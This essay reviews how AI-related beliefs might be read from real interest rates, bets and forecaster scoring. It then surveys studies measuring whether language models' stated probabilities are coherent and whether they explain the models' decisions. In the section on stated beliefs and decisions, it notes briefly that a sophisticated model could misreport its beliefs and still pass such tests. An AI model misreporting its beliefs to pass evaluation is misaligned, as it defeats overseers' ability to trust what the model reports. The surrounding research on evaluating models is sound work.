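Everyone who saves gives up money now for money in a future that may not come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking for beliefs about AI in real interest rates for this reason. People who expect extinction see no point in saving. People who expect AI to make them much richer also save less, because they will need the money less later. In either case lenders become scarcer and real interest rates should rise. The simplest version of the theory is

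r = ρ + γg + x,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, x is the annual probability of extinction, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, growth of 1% with no risk of extinction gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 0.5% with a 1% annual risk of extinction gives 3% as well, so the rate alone can't distinguish hope from fear.

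In support of the theory, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. When they first posted the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since then. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026) put the real yield on 30-year US inflation-protected bonds at 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) described long-term real yields as far above their usual level in recent decades. But AI is only one possible cause. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big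 jumps after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US-Iran war.

These yields do make it unlikely that most investors share Colbourn's fears and act on them. If they all gave extinction before 2030 a probability of 40%, and would otherwise lend at 5%, they would demand about 20.6% a year, the same rate as in the 2026 bet. Smaller probabilities are much harder to detect. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add only about 0.07 percentage points to the rate.

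Investors who fear extinction may also be unable to move the market. An investor could bet that long-term bonds will fall in price, but she benefits only if others come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. If nobody else is convinced until the end, any profit comes too late to spend, as with a direct bet on extinction.

### Why yields fell when new models came out

The most direct test found evidence against the simple theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when Metaculus forecasters brought forward their estimate for the arrival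 of general AI.

Taken literally, the theory implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the declines in probability add up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade, and then become less worried or less hopeful as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

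One explanation comes from a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and therefore save more. A second explanation is that rich households save much of what they gain from AI, which increases the demand for bonds.

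Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt that this explains the fall in yields, because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

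Even the claim that expected growth raises interest rates depends on the kind of growth people expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if AI brings new goods, such as cures for diseases that no amount of money can treat today, people may want to save more to buy them. An interest rate reflects how much savers want safe money later, and investors who share a belief about AI may want it for opposite reasons.

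### Bets on nearer events

Another approach is to bet on something that would happen while the winner can still collect. Caplan has such a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan himself judges it plausible that such a change has happened by the end of 2044. Because a change in either direction counts, the bet doesn't show which one Karnofsky thinks more likely.

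A bet on a narrower event would be more informative, but the observer would still need to know how likely the bettor thinks extinction is with and without that event. Suppose she gives a 20% probability to an AI escaping its developers' control and causing a major disaster by 2035. If she puts the probability of extinction at 25% after such a disaster and 1% without one, her overall probability of extinction is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 5.8%. If the 25% were only 2.5%, the total would be 1.3%. A bet on the disaster can reveal the 20%, but not her probabilities of extinction with and without it, which make a larger difference to the total.

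The bet may not even reveal her 20% probability of a disaster. If she cares about money only in futures where humanity survives, she will price the bet using the chance of a disaster given survival, which is 0.20 × 0.75 divided by 0.942, her overall chance of survival. She will therefore pay only 16 cents for a ticket that returns $1 after a disaster. She would pay even less if she thought the disaster was more likely to end humanity.

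Betting on safety measures, such as a moratorium on new data centers, partly avoids this problem, because the bettor is more likely to be alive to collect if the measure passes. But her price mostly reflects her view of politics. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone and someone who thinks AI is harmless may both think a moratorium very unlikely.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

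In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which organizers split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. The organizers can pay as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about extinction in 2100. On questions whose answers later became known, Karger and colleagues found that these forecasts were about as accurate as those of people rewarded for predicting the events themselves.

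Reciprocal scoring works if each forecaster thinks the other group will look at the evidence and answer honestly, because her best guess at their answer is then close to her best guess at the truth. But a forecaster with an unusual opinion can expect a better score if she hides it. If she gives extinction a probability of 30% and expects the other group's median to be 1%, she should answer 1%. The method therefore measures what she thinks other forecasters believe.

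It also can't detect an error that both groups share. If a question's wording led everyone in both groups to answer 1 in 15 million, as one version did for the median member of the public, every forecaster would get a perfect score.

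## Language models as bettors

The wording of a question can shift a whole group's answers. To measure that shift in one person, an observer would have to ask her the same thing many times and make her forget each answer before the next question. This is impossible with people but easy with a language model, because a new session normally starts with no record of earlier ones. The observer can ask for a probability in one session, offer a bet in a second and ask about the opposite event in a third. The model then can't hedge one answer against another, as many people did in experiments on ambiguity, or adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. For this reason, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) keep stated beliefs and decisions in separate sessions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

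Savage's method needs a bettor who prefers a $100 prize to nothing, but a model has nothing to spend the money on. Yamin and colleagues doubt that an experimenter can credibly reward a model in a simulation, and they think it is hard to justify assuming that a model has any particular utility function. A model may resemble the Zen monk, who has beliefs but prefers no outcome to any other. Some researchers use play money anyway. In the pilot experiment in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet on how well other models would perform, and the size of the stake served as a measure of confidence. But a model has no more reason to report its confidence honestly through a play-money stake than through a stated probability. Most studies therefore check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

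### Guaranteed profit as a measure

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about its return on the next trading day. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The sample was 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date in late 2025. With all the variations described below, Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers.

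By de Finetti's theorem, the 14 answers are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar wanted to know how incoherent they were, so they treated each answer as a price and calculated the largest profit that an outsider could guarantee from bets whose prizes total $1. If the outsider bets b_i on event i at price p_i, and M_ij is 1 when event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the measure is

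max over b of min over j of Σ b_i(M_ij − p_i), where Σ|b_i| ≤ 1.

A negative b_i means that the outsider sells the bet.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the whole range. The outsider buys a ticket on each part, each with a prize of a third of a dollar, for 26.11 cents in total. He sells a ticket with the same prize on the whole range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either part, the prize he collects covers the prize he owes. If it falls in neither, nobody owes anything. He makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens, a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

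This is also the smallest adjustment that makes the model's numbers coherent, if we measure an adjustment by its largest single change. Raising each part and lowering the whole by a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011, closes the gap. (Least-squares repair minimizes the sum of the squared changes instead.)

To see why the two quantities are equal, suppose that some coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.011 of every price. Someone who held those probabilities would expect to gain at most 0.011 per dollar of prizes on any single bet, and therefore on any combination of bets. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so no Dutch book can earn more than 0.011 per dollar of prizes. The other half of the proof, that the outsider can always reach this limit, follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

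The measure gives a gap of two percentage points the same weight everywhere on the scale. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and a narrower event 0.52, the outsider can guarantee a profit of 0.01. He can guarantee the same profit if the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.021, although the second is 21 times the first. The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) calculates the profit against an automated trader whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. That measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, so it would be better for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

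### From a fifth of a cent to 20 cents

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002, still far more than rounding could produce. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. On average, at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

More coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but the differences in accuracy were small. The models' average quadratic scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while a forecaster who always said 0.50 would have scored 0.25. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have improved their accuracy. More capable models may also be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate.

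Andrews and Sarkar then changed the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often each range occurred in the last 60 days | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
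| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Usually higher |

Some of the irrelevant notes raised the profit about tenfold. The two worst were from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and from a user who felt optimistic. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the answers less coherent. A number such as 70% could reduce coherence by pulling the answers for an event and its opposite in the same direction, so that they add up to more than 1.

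Random error can't explain much of the incoherence between the model's answers to different questions. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, the model gave the same answer every time to 95% of them, and averaging the repeats reduced the incoherence only a little.

The guaranteed profit was higher when questions linked several events. Adding questions about combinations of two stocks' returns raised it by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets with the same number of events. The profit was still 0.0010 higher for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher for two days, when the set included every part of some event instead of scattered parts of several.

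### One session or many

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal reported a similar test on real forecasting questions. They took questions about politics, business and world events from ForecastBench, a collection used to test AI forecasting, and wrote logically related versions of them. The table shows three pairs of answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate sessions, and the profit each pair guarantees.

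| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
| When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold 70% or more of the Donbass? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% | 0.10 |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

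Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each of these three kinds of error. For almost every combination of model and error, more than half of the scenarios produced a contradiction when the model answered related questions in separate sessions. When it answered them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model.

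These rates include contradictions of any size, so they don't show how serious the incoherence was. Some pairs also aren't quite equivalent. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" a rule and the second is whether they will "strike down" the same rule, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no record shared across sessions to apply them to. That seems right, but it makes coherence within one conversation weak evidence of a settled belief. A model that has just given an event a probability of 35% can get 65% for the opposite event by subtraction, even if it would have given a different answer in a new session.

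Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a reason to expect a language model's probabilities to contradict each other across contexts. Language models first learn by predicting text, and their training text comes from many authors who disagree. Suppose that half of the authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A perfect predictor of such text would give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one. An outsider could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in the informal context, sell it for 60 cents in the formal one, and make 20 cents. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction, because both answers are already correct predictions of what an author would write.

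### Separating noise from lasting contradictions

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models newer than those in the October test on constructed questions with known answers. For example, a model receives reports from several news sources, along with each source's record. In separate sessions, it gives the probability that a claim is true, the probability that a certain source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. The first answer should equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chances that the source is careful or careless. Our bettor failed a similar test when she gave the threshold event a probability of 0.40 directly but 0.44 after considering a leak of the answers.

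GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its weighted averages by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. To find out how much of each model's gap was noise, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but some of Gemini's contradictions remained in every wording. Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent.

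Within every model, larger gaps between two answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. Still, an observer can use the gap to spot unreliable answers before anyone knows the outcome.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured noise by repeating identical questions to Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The questions were about classifying a passage, not about the future. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what noise alone would produce. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14, much like the students' estimates for causes of death in Tversky and Koehler's study.

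### One hidden belief behind 16 answers

If a model's answers disagree, an observer could either stop attributing a belief to it or treat each answer as a noisy sign of one. Smolin and Wilder (2026) took the second approach with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

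For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. In three, it judged how likely the event was, once as a number and twice as a category. In another, it made a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 prompts covered four decision problems, each presented in three forms.

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet that pays off if the event happens | Cost of missing the event |
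|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times a false alarm |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times a false alarm |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times a false alarm |

Someone who maximizes expected points would need the same degree of belief to act in all three versions of a row. The bet in the second row has the same 1:4 odds as the bet on explosive growth.

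Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one hidden degree of belief, z, in each case. Its stated probability varies around z. Its chance of acting rises with z according to

logit(chance of acting) = β·(logit(z) − logit(t)),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), t is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β says how sharply its behavior changes there. If t is 0.20 and β is 3, a model with a belief of 0.15 takes the bet 26% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.40 takes it 95% of the time. One accepted bet therefore reveals little. But if the model also refuses to act when the threshold is 33.3%, and does so in all three versions, its belief is probably between 0.20 and 0.33.

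The researchers estimated t and β for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The method also predicted these models' choices well in a new domain and in a form of decision left out of the fitting, such as bets. Its success in these new settings is strong evidence that the answers have a common source, because a fit to familiar prompts might only have captured habits specific to each prompt.

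For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative, and their decisions depended on how the problem was framed: they often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to act in an equivalent problem. If such a model takes the 1:4 bet only when its belief is above 0.30, an observer who sees it refuse would infer a belief below 0.20, when it might be 0.28. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the higher threshold is a mistake or something like risk aversion. The effect is largely absent in the strongest models.

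Even a capable model may not hold the same belief in every session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Sessions that reasoned differently could therefore reach somewhat different beliefs, but these overlapped enough for answers from one session to help predict decisions in another.

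### Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

Yamin and colleagues' tests, first posted in February 2026, deal with the missing prize by assuming almost nothing about what a model values. They assume only that the value of an action depends on which action it is and whether the patient is ill.

The first test checks whether the stated probability includes everything the model knows about the illness. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If 30% is the belief behind its decisions, the patients it then diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest of that group. If they are ill more often, the decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. The second test checks whether higher stated probabilities lead the model towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

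They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the decisions often added little information to the stated probabilities. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the other three, and for two of those three the average reduction may have been zero. In the second test, nine combinations clearly showed the expected pattern, and only one, Llama on the task about children with fever, clearly violated it.

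A pass shows only that some nearly rational decision maker with the model's stated belief could have behaved the same way, not that the model holds that belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. They also found that the models that did well on these tests weren't reliably the most coherent, so coherence needs a separate check.

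### Training for coherence

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes that developers use guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. They could do this even for events decades away, because guaranteed profit can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. He extends the idea to choices by having a model divide a budget among several possible states at changing prices, much as people did in the experiment with 50 budgets. Developers could then use a condition published by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito in 2015 to check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the choices. This is a version of Savage's theory for a finite number of choices, and Andrews knows of no published test of it on language models. The penalty would also discourage ambiguity aversion. He points out that some people might want a system to be ambiguity averse when it faces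 real uncertainty, and that weaker versions of the condition allow this.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show how training for coherence can fail. He trained a small model to answer factual questions and penalized it for contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between two formats of the same question. The contradictions over negation almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model's probabilities stopped tracking the truth. A model can avoid such contradictions by giving every statement a probability of 0.50, or by giving extreme probabilities that are consistent but wrong, and both happened in these experiments.

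In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a quadratic penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements he knew to be true or false. Eight of ten runs avoided this collapse. The typical guaranteed profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell from 0.237 before training to 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. When he repeated this with a model almost five times as large, one of four runs still collapsed. AI milestones that have never happened don't have known outcomes to train on, so developers would have to use known facts from other subjects and hope that the accuracy carries over.

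A coherent model can also be much less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose one model gives the threshold event a probability of 0.38 and its opposite 0.58, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Only the second is coherent. If the event doesn't happen, the first model's squared errors add up to 0.3208 and the second's to 1.805.

Training models for coherence could also make it a less useful measure. Among the 15 models, coherence was a good guide to accuracy, perhaps because both came from general ability. But a developer who trains directly for coherence can raise it without improving accuracy or general ability, so an observer who then chooses the most coherent model may get one that is consistent but not especially accurate.

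### From stock returns to the threshold event

Stock returns are an easy case because the prompt gives the model 60 past returns and it can count how many fell in each range, whereas the threshold event has no such record. Andrews and Sarkar tested a somewhat closer case by asking about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, almost four times the figure for the next day's return. This shows that an observer can measure coherence long before an outcome is known. But the prompt still included the past returns, and daily returns have a long history.

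No one seems to have published a coherence test of models' forecasts of AI milestones. Filbry and colleagues came closest, with questions about whether Anthropic's valuation would reach various amounts between $1 trillion and $1.75 trillion by the end of 2026.

An observer could easily run such a test by asking, in separate sessions, for the probability that a released model scores at least 90% by the date, at least 95%, and at least 90% but below 95%. If the answers were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.22, the last two would add up to 0.47 instead of 0.40, and an outsider could guarantee a profit of 2.3 cents per dollar of prizes. The observer could also add later deadlines, opposite events and bets at stated odds, and fit one hidden belief to all the answers. But the first of Yamin and colleagues' tests would not work before the deadline, because it needs many cases with known outcomes.

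Contradictory probabilities may be more common for AI than for stocks. People who write about AI disagree strongly and often in recognizable styles, as in Dragonevskiy's example, so a question phrased like an enthusiast's blog post and one phrased like a skeptic's could produce different probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also warn that later stages of training may distort a model's stated probabilities. Developers have more reason to shape their models' answers about AI than about share prices, so an observer should compare stated probabilities with decisions here too.

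None of these checks would reveal a wrong probability that is coherent with the others. For example, Claude's 0.05% for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been coherent with 99.95% for no proof.
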